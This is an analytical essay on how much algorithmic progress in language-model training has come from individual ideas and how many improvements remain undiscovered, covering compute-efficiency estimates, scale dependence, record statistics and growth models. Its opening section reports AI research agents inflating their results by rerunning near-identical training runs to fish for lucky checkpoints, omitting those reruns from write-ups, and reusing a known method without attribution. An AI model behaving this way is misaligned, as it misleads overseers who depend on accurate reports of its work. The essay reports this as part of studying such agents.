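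The experimenters picked Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and its task was to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training considerably. At similar training times it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

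Both agents reported more progress than they had made. When they stopped improving, they repeated almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up left the reruns out. Owen and Bye could discount these gains because they had the full transcripts, but someone with only the write-ups would have counted them as successes.

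The 15% is hard to turn into a hit rate because it comes from two agents and one problem, and the comparison is itself subject to survivorship bias. Owen and Bye compared the agents with SDPO, a project that had gone well enough to become a paper. Nobody knows how many human teams with the same goal and 3,000 GPU-hours would have ended up with nothing. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same starting point and budget, and count the ones that failed.

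Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, so Owen and Bye tested whether knowing the method would help. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly, so its log would list a method that works as a failed idea.

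## How much the successful ideas add up to

A hit rate measures how often ideas work, but not how much they help. Fifty independent improvements of 1.02× make training about 2.7 times as efficient, and one good discovery could do the same. Anyone estimating how much improvement is left therefore needs to know the size of past gains as well as their number.

### Halving every eight months

The best-known estimate of the total comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses data on about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, the amount of text it trained on and how well it predicted standard test passages. It fits a formula in which performance improves with size, with data and with each passing year, and uses the yearly improvement as its measure of better algorithms. On this measure, the compute needed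 for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho and colleagues calculate that algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Failed ideas missing from the record cannot distort this estimate, but extending the trend over many years magnifies its uncertainty. If the compute needed for training halved every 14 months, the gain would be only about 200×, while halving every 5 months would give about 3 million×. They also warn that their data contain no direct evidence of a gain of even 10,000×.

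Developers also tended to introduce better methods and bigger budgets together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

A newer estimate, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), is higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. It estimates the effect of compute alone from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one recipe at several sizes. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). The leading models gained a further 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about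 sixfold a year.

The slope is the weak point of the sixfold estimate. Using only the second Llama family gives 4× a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×, so the estimate is best read as "probably several times a year".

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. The 2024 study had attributed 60% to 95% of earlier performance gains to compute. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, points out that the largest models could have used more operations, since Kaplan said only "most". Capabilities also depend on training data and on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what worked. Kaplan's account is good evidence that software improved a lot,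 but it does not show how much of the improvement came from changes to architectures or optimisers.

### Gains that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× by measuring individual improvements. They tested single components on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the normalisation step to before each layer's main calculation. Replacing an older optimiser with AdamW gained 1.67×, and a newer way of tracking word order gained 1.44×. Changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

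The four components described earlier gained only 1.33× together, instead of 3.55×. A comparison with the LSTM shows a similar shortfall. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

The second shortfall is not independent evidence of overlap. The 21.7× is the same 3.55× multiplied by about 6.1× for moving from the LSTM to an old-style transformer. Replacing 3.55× with the measured 1.33× gives 8.1×, almost exactly the measured result. Nearly all of the overlap is therefore among the same four components, and it was measured in one very small model.

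Even so, overlap could greatly change a forecast. The rich world described earlier had 200 undiscovered improvements of 1.03× each, worth about 370× if they were independent. If overlap shrank the logarithm of that total in the same proportion as it did for these four components, the 370× would become about 4×. With the alternative estimate of 2.7× for the four components, it would become about 100×. Two hundred unknown ideas may overlap less than these four did, but the range shows that a count of improvements is, by itself, a poor guide to their combined effect. Karpathy's agent avoided the problem because it measured every gain on top of the earlier ones.

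Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers for changes that were too hard to test in such a small model. These were about 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these, the total at small scale was about 76×, and the headline figure is roughly 290 times larger.

### One discovery that looks like several

Scale dependence could explain much of that gap. Suppose a new design needs a tenth as much compute as the old one in a training run of 10^18 operations, and its advantage doubles each time compute rises tenfold. Suppose also that developers adopt it, increase their compute tenfold every year and discover nothing else.

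| Year | Compute used with the new design | Compute the old design would need | Gain over the old design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 10^19 | 10× |
| 1 | 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 | 20× |
| 2 | 10^20 | 4 × 10^21 | 40× |
| 3 | 10^21 | 8 × 10^22 | 80× |

Researchers had one idea, in year 0, and its gain would have stayed at 10× if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Because compute grew, someone who compares each year's model with the old design will conclude that algorithms are getting twice as efficient every year.

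Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. Some loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable, so they subtracted an estimate of that part. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the remaining loss by about 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. Old-style and modern transformers improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that refinements like SwiGLU help about equally at every size.

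They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that size, replacing the LSTM with the transformer gives a 352× gain. The Chinchilla correction, which changed how developers balance model size against data, contributes another 3.7×, and everything else contributes 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide up the total is by logarithms, which attributes 88% of it to the first two changes.

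The 88% depends on extrapolating from the experiment's largest training runs, which used roughly 10^17 operations, to 2023 runs about 100,000 times as large. With the loss at 10^16 operations held at its measured value, the total would be 485× if the difference between the two rates of improvement were 25% smaller than the experiment found, and 35,860× if it were 25% larger. The LSTM might also scale better with more careful tuning, since few researchers have tried to scale one up. The two big changes still make up most of the total in all these cases, so their majority share is more reliable than the total itself.

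The 3,360× total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from better data, better tokenisation, errors in the extrapolation or a long tail of innovations they did not include. About ten independent gains of 1.2× would close it. But both totals are so uncertain that there may be no gap.

In the 2024 estimate, the transformer had contributed much less, about 7.2×, or 20% of the total. In that calculation the transformer's advantage hardly changes with scale, so any further widening looks like the effect of time. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of scale itself changed from year to year. These fitted the data almost as well, so the data could not show which kind of formula was right.

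If the newer reconstruction is roughly correct, past gains were extremely uneven in size. The four reverted components together gave a 1.33× gain, or about 1.07× each. More than 80 independent gains of that size would be needed to equal the transformer's 352×. A researcher could therefore have a high success rate for years and still contribute less than a single rare discovery does.

Measuring progress against a recent baseline removes most of the distortion. In the invented example above, comparing each year's design with the previous year's would show no progress after year 0. Davidson guesses that AI companies do something like this every few months, and uses more invented numbers to show how much distortion remains. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 to match it. The gain appears to be 3.3×. If the company instead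 tested the 2026 recipe at 2025's scale of 10^25 operations, it might find that the old recipe needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, a gain of 2.5×. The 3.3× estimate would then be moderately too high.

### The Chinchilla correction

Developers with more compute can train a larger model, use more text, or do both. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of the extra compute into size. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow equally, each to about 3.2 times its previous amount for the same increase in compute. They used the new rule to train a model called Chinchilla.

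Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how the gain from the correction changes with scale, which makes the correction an unusually clear example of scale dependence. By their formula, the newer rule gains almost nothing at 10^19 operations, 1.2× at 10^20, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18× at 10^24. A researcher testing both rules on small models would have had no reason to switch. Later work traced the original mistake partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments.

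The larger figures are doubtful. Ho and colleagues put the gain at 2× to 4× for the leading models of their time, and nobody knows how closely developers had followed the 2020 advice. A company that had already been using more text than the advice recommended gained less from the correction.

Byrnes points out that discovering the error required a series of very expensive training runs. The new rule fits in one sentence, though, so it could easily be mistaken for a cheap improvement that everyone had overlooked.

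### Ten times since 2018

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have made training at most about ten times as efficient since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. He allows 2× or 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for five other well-known changes, and another 2× for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues did not study. The last factor is a guess, and an earlier version of the post put the total at 3× to 5×.

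Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a very different impression. In 2025 he wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements, often of about 1.2×, sometimes of about 2× and occasionally of about 10×. He guessed that together they amounted to about 4× a year, which eight independent gains of 1.2× would be enough to produce. Amodei can see unpublished improvements that outsiders miss, so his view deserves considerable weight.

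Byrnes suspects that some of these gains are double-counted. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed, then buys more chips, and the figure drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. If engineers bring it back up to 60%, that is a real 1.5× improvement over 40%, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% should not count it again. Gains of this kind are also limited, because no chip can run above 100%.

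As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a small language model. The trained model matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of tests of knowledge and reasoning. Karpathy estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training the nanochat model cost $73. That is about a 600-fold reduction in seven years, which seems far more than Byrnes's tally allows.

But cost also falls when chips get cheaper and data gets better. Byrnes suggests that the 600× could consist of:

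- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from using the hardware more efficiently
- 8× from better data

He chose these factors so that they multiply to exactly 600. Learning algorithms could have contributed 10× and data 4× with the same total. The check shows that a modest role for core algorithms is compatible with a huge fall in cost, but it cannot confirm the split. The combined contribution of everything except cheaper hardware is more solid, at about 100× in seven years, a halving time of almost 13 months.

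### Data, experts and post-training

The evidence is better on how the gains divide between models and data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published recipes and public text datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In training runs of 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a 12× gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7× gain.

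The 3.7× is close to the 5× that Byrnes guessed for nanochat. Data and recipes helped mostly independently, so their gains multiply to about 44×, which again corresponds to a halving time of about 13 months. The agreement is encouraging, but both comparisons involve small models that anyone can train from public information.

Data gains count as algorithmic improvements, so Byrnes's 10× is much too low as an estimate of everything researchers have found since 2018. Data might also be a good place to look for easy improvements. Patel and Han mention AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many such improvements directly, by training a model on each version of the data and comparing the results. Nobody has published how many text-filtering methods developers tried and abandoned, so the share of attempts that succeed is even less clear for data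 than for architectures.

The 12× may not hold for larger models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from lower-quality text without much harm. Strict filtering can hurt a large model if it leaves so little text that training has to repeat the same passages many times.

Mixture of experts may have contributed more than the 2× gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. Forethought cites one paper that estimates a 7× gain at 10^22 operations and another that estimates 20× at 10^20. In both, the gain grows with scale. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360× to about 11,800×. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction would then make up about 77% of the total. But mixture of experts would also count as scale-dependent, and the three together would account for 97%.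 A larger gain from mixture of experts would therefore weaken the claim that two changes produced nearly all the progress, but strengthen the claim that progress depended on scale.

Most of these estimates also leave out post-training, everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason at length before answering improved them about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would, although such models cost more to run. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so even a perfect record of that loss would miss these gains.

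A much higher estimate includes them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, puts progress between 2023 and 2025 at 16× to 60× a year. It compares models that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model.

Catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier of efficiency. Suppose the first model to reach some level used 10^26 operations, but a more careful developer could have reached it with 2 × 10^25. If another company reaches it a year later with 2 × 10^24, the measured gain is 50×, although the best available methods improved only tenfold. Training a small model on a larger model's answers inflates the figure further if nobody counts the larger model's compute. The 2025 estimate of sixfold progress excluded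 models known to have learned this way.

Efficiency is also too narrow a measure for some of the most useful ideas. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting longer texts into memory. An idea like this might save no compute in a small run and still be essential in a large one. It will count for little or nothing in a tally of compute-equivalent gains.

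### When compute stays fixed

Forethought concludes from scale dependence that algorithms would have improved more slowly if compute had not grown. Using an earlier version of the results by Gundlach and colleagues, it compares a total gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 with a gain of 155× for someone who had stayed at 10^18 operations throughout. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch to the transformer, so the remaining progress at fixed compute was far slower still.

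The latest version of the results has different totals but a similar contrast. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress up to 2023 may have amounted to only a 20× gain at 10^16 operations, compared with 3,360× at the scale of 2023. The slower rates are more relevant to a forecast in which the supply of chips stays fixed, though leading companies would hold compute fixed far above 10^18.

Forethought's second conclusion is that more compute can make failed ideas succeed. One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs while generating text. According to Epoch AI, it seemed to offer little when researchers first tested it in 2019, because their models were so small that memory was not much of a problem. It became important once models grew. Zhao and colleagues suggested that HyperConnections failed in their retest for the same reason, although mistakes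 in the retest are at least as likely an explanation.

Greater scale also makes such ideas easier to notice. In the noisy test described earlier, an idea with a true gain of 1.03× had a 15% chance of passing. If its gain grows to 1.3× in a larger model, it will almost certainly pass. Forethought gives the example of the transformer, which in 2026 would obviously beat an LSTM even if it were badly built. Researchers with more compute may therefore need less research taste to find the same idea.

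Some ideas work at small scale but fail at larger scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps at small scale but becomes harmful with enough compute. A lab that moves to larger training runs may have to retest the ideas that worked before, as well as those that failed.

How many improvements remain therefore depends on when compute stops growing. Forethought suggests that if AI systems took over the research once training runs had reached 10^32 operations, they might find many algorithms that would not have helped at 10^27. Past gains are a poor guide to how much those algorithms would help, since nobody has yet been able to test ideas at that scale.

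## Inferring what is left from hits and misses

If training runs stopped growing, the number of improvements still to find would be the number of untested ideas times the share of them that work. A low hit rate on past experiments doesn't determine either figure. If one idea in 500 works and researchers have a million left to test, they have 2,000 improvements left to find, compared with ten if one idea in five works but only fifty are left.

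### Three hundred more or twenty more

Suppose researchers have tested 700 ideas and found 20 that work, the same numbers as in Karpathy's run, and can list another 10,000 untested ideas. If the untested ideas are as good on average as the tested ones, about 286 of them (10,000 × 20/700) will work. Twenty successes is a small sample, so the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 175 to 440.

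Now suppose the researchers tried their most promising ideas first, and the number of hits halves with each further 700 trials. The next 700 trials give ten hits, the 700 after that give five, and so on. These add up to only about 20 more hits, however long the list is.

The log of the first 700 trials is almost useless for telling these cases apart. If the hit rate was already falling at that speed, about 11.7 of the 20 successes should have come in the first 350 trials, compared with 10 if the rate was constant. But a constant rate would produce 12 or more in the first half about a quarter of the time. Testing another 700 ideas would be far more informative, because the expected number of successes is 20 if the rate is constant and 10 if it is falling. A researcher who took 15 or more successes as the sign of a constant rate would be wrong about one time in ten.

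The truth is probably somewhere in between, since researchers try promising ideas first but can't rank them perfectly. The better they are at choosing, the harder it is to infer what is left from their hit rate. Someone with perfect judgement would have a hit rate of 100% until the good ideas ran out and 0% from then on, so their early record would give no indication of how many were left. A falling hit rate therefore partly reflects skill at choosing. A new researcher who ranks ideas differently might succeed with some that the first one left until last.

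### New bests become rare in any pool

Counting this way assumes that successes add up, but many ideas are alternatives for the same part of a model. For example, a feed-forward layer uses one activation function, so a new function helps only if it beats the best one so far.

Suppose each idea's true gain is an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution, so that no two are exactly equal. After n draws, one of them is the largest. Nothing distinguishes the draws except their order, so each is equally likely to be that one, and the chance that the nth draw is a new best is 1/n. These chances add up, so the expected number of new bests in N draws is

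1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.577.

For 700 draws this is 6.55 + 0.58, or about 7.1. *Extremes and Records* (2019) points out that the shape of the distribution doesn't affect this number. The earlier example of 700 useless changes used the same sum, 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/700, but left out the initial 1, which gave six lucky successes.

The number of new bests varies from one search to another. According to *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017), when draws are independent, whether one sets a record does not affect whether another does, so the variances add. The nth draw contributes (1/n)(1 − 1/n), which gives a total variance of 5.5 over 700 draws and a standard deviation of 2.3. Nearly all searches of this length would produce between two and twelve new bests. Karpathy's agent could keep 20 changes because it built each one on the last instead of picking a single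 winner.

Doubling the number of trials from 700 to 1,400 adds only ln 2, or about 0.7, to the expected number of new bests. The chance that a trial sets a new best falls tenfold whenever the number of past trials rises tenfold. This happens whether the pool has enormous gains left or almost none.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a stronger version that accounts for how good the current best is. Let p be the chance that the next draw beats the best of K draws. p is at least m/K exactly when all K draws missed the top m/K of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − m/K)^K. This approaches e^−m as K grows, so for large K, p is about 1/K times a random number that averages 1.

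In about one search in ten, the best of the first 700 trials is so good that the next trial has less than a one in 7,000 chance of beating it. The researchers might conclude that the pool was empty, when in fact they had been lucky.

### Same hits, different futures

The size of each new best depends heavily on the distribution of gains. In the table below, the expected best gain after 700 ideas is 10% for every distribution. The bounded distribution spreads gains evenly between zero and a ceiling just above 10%. In the exponential distribution, gains become rarer by a constant factor with each extra percentage point. In the Pareto distribution, gains twice as large are a quarter as common, so a few can be very large.

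| Ideas tried | Expected new bests | Best gain if bounded | Best gain if exponential | Best gain if Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4.8 | 9.9% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| 700 | 7.1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 7,000 | 9.4 | 10.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| 70,000 | 11.7 | 10.0% | 16.5% | 100% |

For the bounded distribution, the expected best gain is the ceiling times N/(N + 1). For the exponential, it is the average gain, 1.4%, times the expected number of new bests. For this Pareto distribution, it grows almost exactly in proportion to the square root of N.

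Someone who knew only which trials had succeeded could not tell the three columns apart, but the steps between successive bests are very different. In the bounded case, each new best closes half the remaining distance to the ceiling on average. In the exponential case, each new best adds 1.4 percentage points on average, whatever the current best. In the Pareto case, each new best is on average twice as large as the previous one.

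Seven new bests are too few to measure these steps well. With the Pareto distribution, the best gain after 700 trials would be between 3.3% and 25% in nine searches out of ten. The gains that fell short of the record are more useful. About 350 of the 700 ideas should have a gain above 5% in the bounded case, about 20 in the exponential case and about one in the Pareto case. With a complete log and accurate measurements, a researcher could easily tell the three cases apart, but a list of records would leave out most of the evidence.

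Accurate measurements are hard to get. If each test has a typical error of 5%, as in the earlier example, noise would hide the differences between small gains. Even perfect measurements can't rule out a ceiling just above the best result so far. An exponential distribution cut off at 11% would produce almost the same 700 results as one with no upper limit, so any forecast of much larger gains depends on an assumption about the unobserved part of the distribution.

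The exponential column also matches a pessimistic argument about self-improving AI, one of three positions that Yudkowsky (2013) presents in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. On this view, the easy finds run out quickly and progress grows only with the logarithm of effort, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. In the exponential column, each tenfold increase in trials adds about 3.2 percentage points. The argument would fail if gains had a Pareto distribution, or if new discoveries kept changing the pool that trials draw from.

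### Fixed pools and new ingredients

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain why progress can stay steady while research effort grows. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, American patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant even though research employment rose sixfold. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) explains this with a model in which researchers draw new production techniques at random.

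In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), the pool of undiscovered techniques never changes, and researchers can patent a technique only if it beats every previous one. Suppose they have made 1,000 draws from the pool for some product and make 50 more this year. They can expect about 0.05 new patents this year, but they need about 52.5 draws to expect the same next year, because the total has grown by 5%. A constant flow of patents therefore requires a growing amount of research.

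For productivity to keep rising by a constant percentage, each patent must on average improve it by a constant percentage, which requires a Pareto distribution. With the Pareto distribution in the table, the best technique improves by about 5% a year if the total number of draws grows by 10% a year. So a fixed pool need not run out in Kortum's model, because progress continues as long as research keeps growing, even though each new best technique is harder to find than the last.

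Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, assumes instead that researchers replenish the pool by combining old ideas into new ones, much as an agricultural research station cross-pollinates plant varieties. Each success can be combined again, so people can think of far more ideas than they can make usable, and the ultimate limit is their capacity to process ideas.

Jones combined the two approaches. The distribution of quality stays fixed, as in Kortum's model, but every new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, because a recipe can include it or leave it out. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and thirty make about a billion. If quality has an exponential distribution, the quality of the best recipe grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and that logarithm is proportional to the number of ingredients. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore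 roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe, without requiring a Pareto distribution.

The weak point for AI research is that somebody has to evaluate all those recipes. At four minutes per experiment, testing every combination of twenty training changes one after another would take about eight years. Thirty changes would take more than 8,000 years. Jones suggests that people can discard most bad combinations quickly, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. If AI systems could do this for training recipes, combinations would be a huge source of improvements at fixed compute. But if they have to train a model to evaluate each combination, most will stay untested.

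Jones also treats the quality of each recipe as independent of the others, while acknowledging that recipes with many shared ingredients may perform similarly. Two training recipes that share 19 of their 20 components will usually perform similarly, so a million combinations contain far fewer than a million independent chances of a large gain.

Sports records offer a way to tell whether a pool is fixed or improving. *Records in a changing world* describes an analysis by Yang, who asked whether population growth could explain how often athletes break Olympic records. If the number of draws grows by a factor a between Games, the chance of a record at each Games approaches 1 − 1/a. Yang estimated a at about 1.08, which gives a chance of about 7%, lower than the actual frequency. Ballerini and Resnick then modeled athletes who steadily improve, and in that model records keep occurring at a constant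 rate.

An AI lab could make the same comparison. If new bests arrive much more often than the growth in experiments would predict, either the pool or the searchers are improving. In a fixed pool, one record does not make the next more likely, but *On the records* (2017) notes that it does when performance is drifting upwards. A cluster of records is therefore also some evidence of improvement, although a lab would need dozens of records to distinguish improvement from chance.

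### When ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) give the best-known evidence of falling returns to research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the growth rate of some measure of a technology by the number of researchers working on that technology, and called the result research productivity. It has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s for the American economy as a whole. It also fell for most of the crops, medical treatments and companies they examined.

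Their clearest case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity was halving about every ten years.

Chips were nowhere near their limit in 1981, even though research productivity had halved in a decade. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 90,000-fold between then and 2014, though each doubling took more research than the last. Someone who concluded in 1981 that the good ideas were running out, because productivity had fallen, would have been wrong.

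Bloom and colleagues use a number, β, to measure how quickly improvements get harder to find. The research needed for a given percentage improvement is proportional to the current level of technology raised to the power β. For chips, β is 0.2, so each doubling of density takes about 15% more research than the last. For the whole economy, β is 3.4, so each doubling of productivity takes more than ten times as much research as the last. The r in takeoff forecasts is roughly the inverse of β. The formula doesn't assume a finite list of ideas or a ceiling on progress, so it allows any level of technology to be reached with enough research.

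Machine learning may follow the same pattern. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted the authors publishing in several areas of machine learning. The number of computer vision researchers grew about tenfold, but progress on standard benchmarks did not speed up. Besiroglu found the same for language processing and for machine learning on graphs. The number of authors is a crude measure of effort, since many may have been trying the same things, but this evidence is closer to the present question than evidence from corn or cancer treatment.

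Measuring progress as percentage growth can also make research look less productive even when it hasn't become harder. Clancy gives the example of cooks who invent one recipe a year. Their cookbook grows by 10% a year when it has ten recipes and by 1% when it has a hundred. He replies that in standard growth models the tools of research improve along with the economy, so a constant number of researchers should sustain a constant percentage growth rate. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

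An article in the magazine Asterisk argues that ideas are as easy to find as ever but markets have become worse at using them. For example, if farmers don't buy a better seed, crop yields stay flat even though the research succeeded. The article relies on the 2025 version of a paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. They estimated that the average company's patents per research dollar had risen by about 50% since 1977, though the estimate was too uncertain to confirm an increase. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, had tripled per research dollar.

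A newer version, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why earlier researchers saw a decline. Patents per research dollar fell among publicly traded companies, which are the easiest to study, but rose across all American companies. Within individual companies, a 10% increase in research spending went with about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and 4.7% more at the end. These correlations do not show that the extra spending produced the extra patents.

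With Kortum's fixed pool of ideas, patents per research dollar should fall as past attempts accumulate. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, a rise is hard to reconcile with a fixed pool. The Asterisk argument holds only if the pool refills at least as fast as researchers draw from it. Fort and colleagues caution that patents represent only some ideas, and that the others may matter more for growth and may be getting harder to find.

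The part of the argument about markets has little bearing on algorithmic improvements. A compute-equivalent gain is measured by training models, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone sells them. Slow adoption can still hide good ideas, as the late use of scaled starting weights showed. But weak competition between companies would not explain why ten times as many computer vision researchers made no faster progress on a benchmark. Machine-learning ideas probably now take more effort to find in some areas, but as with chips, a very large number could still remain.

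### What two groups both find

Ecologists often estimate how many animals live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later counting how many in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many improvements remain undiscovered.

Suppose one research group finds 30 improvements and another, working separately, finds 24, with 12 in common. The first group found half of the second group's improvements. If those 24 are a fair sample of everything there is to find, the first group also found half of the total, so the total is about 60. The groups have found 42 different improvements between them, so about 18 are left.

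The estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. It is sensitive to luck. If the true total were 60, an overlap of 8 or 16 would not be very surprising, but would give an estimate of 90 or 45.

Secrecy doesn't change the estimate on average if a company withholds its findings at random. If the second group published only half of its 24 improvements, the expected overlap would also halve, and the estimate would still be 30 × 12 / 6, or 60. But companies have most reason to hide what their rivals don't already have. If the second group published all 12 shared improvements and only two of its others, the estimate would be 30 × 14 / 12, or 35, which is lower than the 42 the groups had already found.

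A shared literature can bias the estimate either way. Two groups that read the same papers will tend to test the same ideas, so their finds overlap too much and the estimate is too low. An overlap of 20 would reduce it to 36. But a group that learns of a rival's discovery may stop looking for it, or find it and not publish. If that reduced the overlap to four, the estimate would rise to 180.

The most serious problem is that some improvements are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are 40 easy improvements, each of which a group has a 60% chance of finding, and 200 hard ones, each with a 3% chance. Each group finds about 30, of which 24 are easy. The expected overlap is about 14.6, almost all of it easy, so the estimate is about 62, when the true total is 240. The estimate leaves out most of the hard improvements, which may be the ones a better searcher would find.

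### Finds that turn up only once

The Good–Turing method, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses many searches instead of two. It estimates the chance that the next find will be new by dividing the number of improvements found exactly once by the total number of finds, including repeats.

Suppose researchers searching independently report 100 successes. Many are repeats, so there are only 40 different improvements, 15 of which were found only once. The estimated chance that the next success will be a new improvement is 15/100, or 15%.

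To see why, suppose one of the 100 finds had come last. It would have been new only if it didn't appear among the other 99, which is true of exactly the 15 that turned up once. Since the order of the searches is arbitrary, 15 in 100 is a good estimate of the chance that the next find will be new.

The 15% is a share of successful experiments, so if 3% of experiments succeed, only 0.45% of all experiments, or about one in 220, produce a new improvement. The 15% also doesn't show how many improvements are left, because it could come from either five that are moderately easy to find or thousands that are each very unlikely to be found.

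Unlike simple capture–recapture, this method does not assume that all improvements are equally easy to find. But the estimate applies only to further searches of the same kind. Someone with better research taste, or with ideas from another field, would have different chances of finding each improvement. Forecasters who expect AI systems to find what humans have missed are relying on this kind of difference.

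Secrecy distorts this estimate badly, because a company will hide an improvement that only it has found. If 10 of the 15 single finds stayed secret, the estimate would fall from 15% to 5 out of 90, or less than 6%. A shared literature also distorts it. If five other groups read about a discovery in a paper and report using it, an outsider may count six independent finds. If researchers avoid problems that others have solved, almost every improvement will appear only once and the pool will look inexhaustible.

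False successes push the estimate up because a lucky result in one search is unlikely to recur in another. If ten of the 15 single finds were noise, the correct figure would again be less than 6%. Researchers would need to retest the single finds before counting them.

Automated research could provide much better data for both methods. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues already has many agents improving the same program, and counting how many searches found each improvement would be enough for a first estimate. But agents built on the same language model were trained on the same papers and behave similarly, so they would tend to find the same improvements, which would make the pool look smaller than it is. Agents from several developers would be a better test, although they too were probably trained on much of the same research.

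### Data that could settle it

Four kinds of data would help to tell a nearly exhausted pool from a rich one:

| Data | Nearly exhausted pool | Rich pool |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs of attempts | Ideas ranked as unpromising almost never work | Some of them still work |
| Sizes of gains, in order | Gains shrink towards zero | Gains stay similar or grow |
| Independent rediscovery | New searches mostly repeat old finds | New searches mostly find different things |
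| Repeated searches with fixed compute | Each search gains much less than the last | Each search gains about as much as the last |

The logs would be most useful if researchers recorded how promising they thought each idea was before testing it. They could then see how quickly the hit rate falls as they go down their ranking. They could also use a small share of their experiments to test ideas chosen at random from those still untested, which would avoid the bias from trying the most promising ones first.

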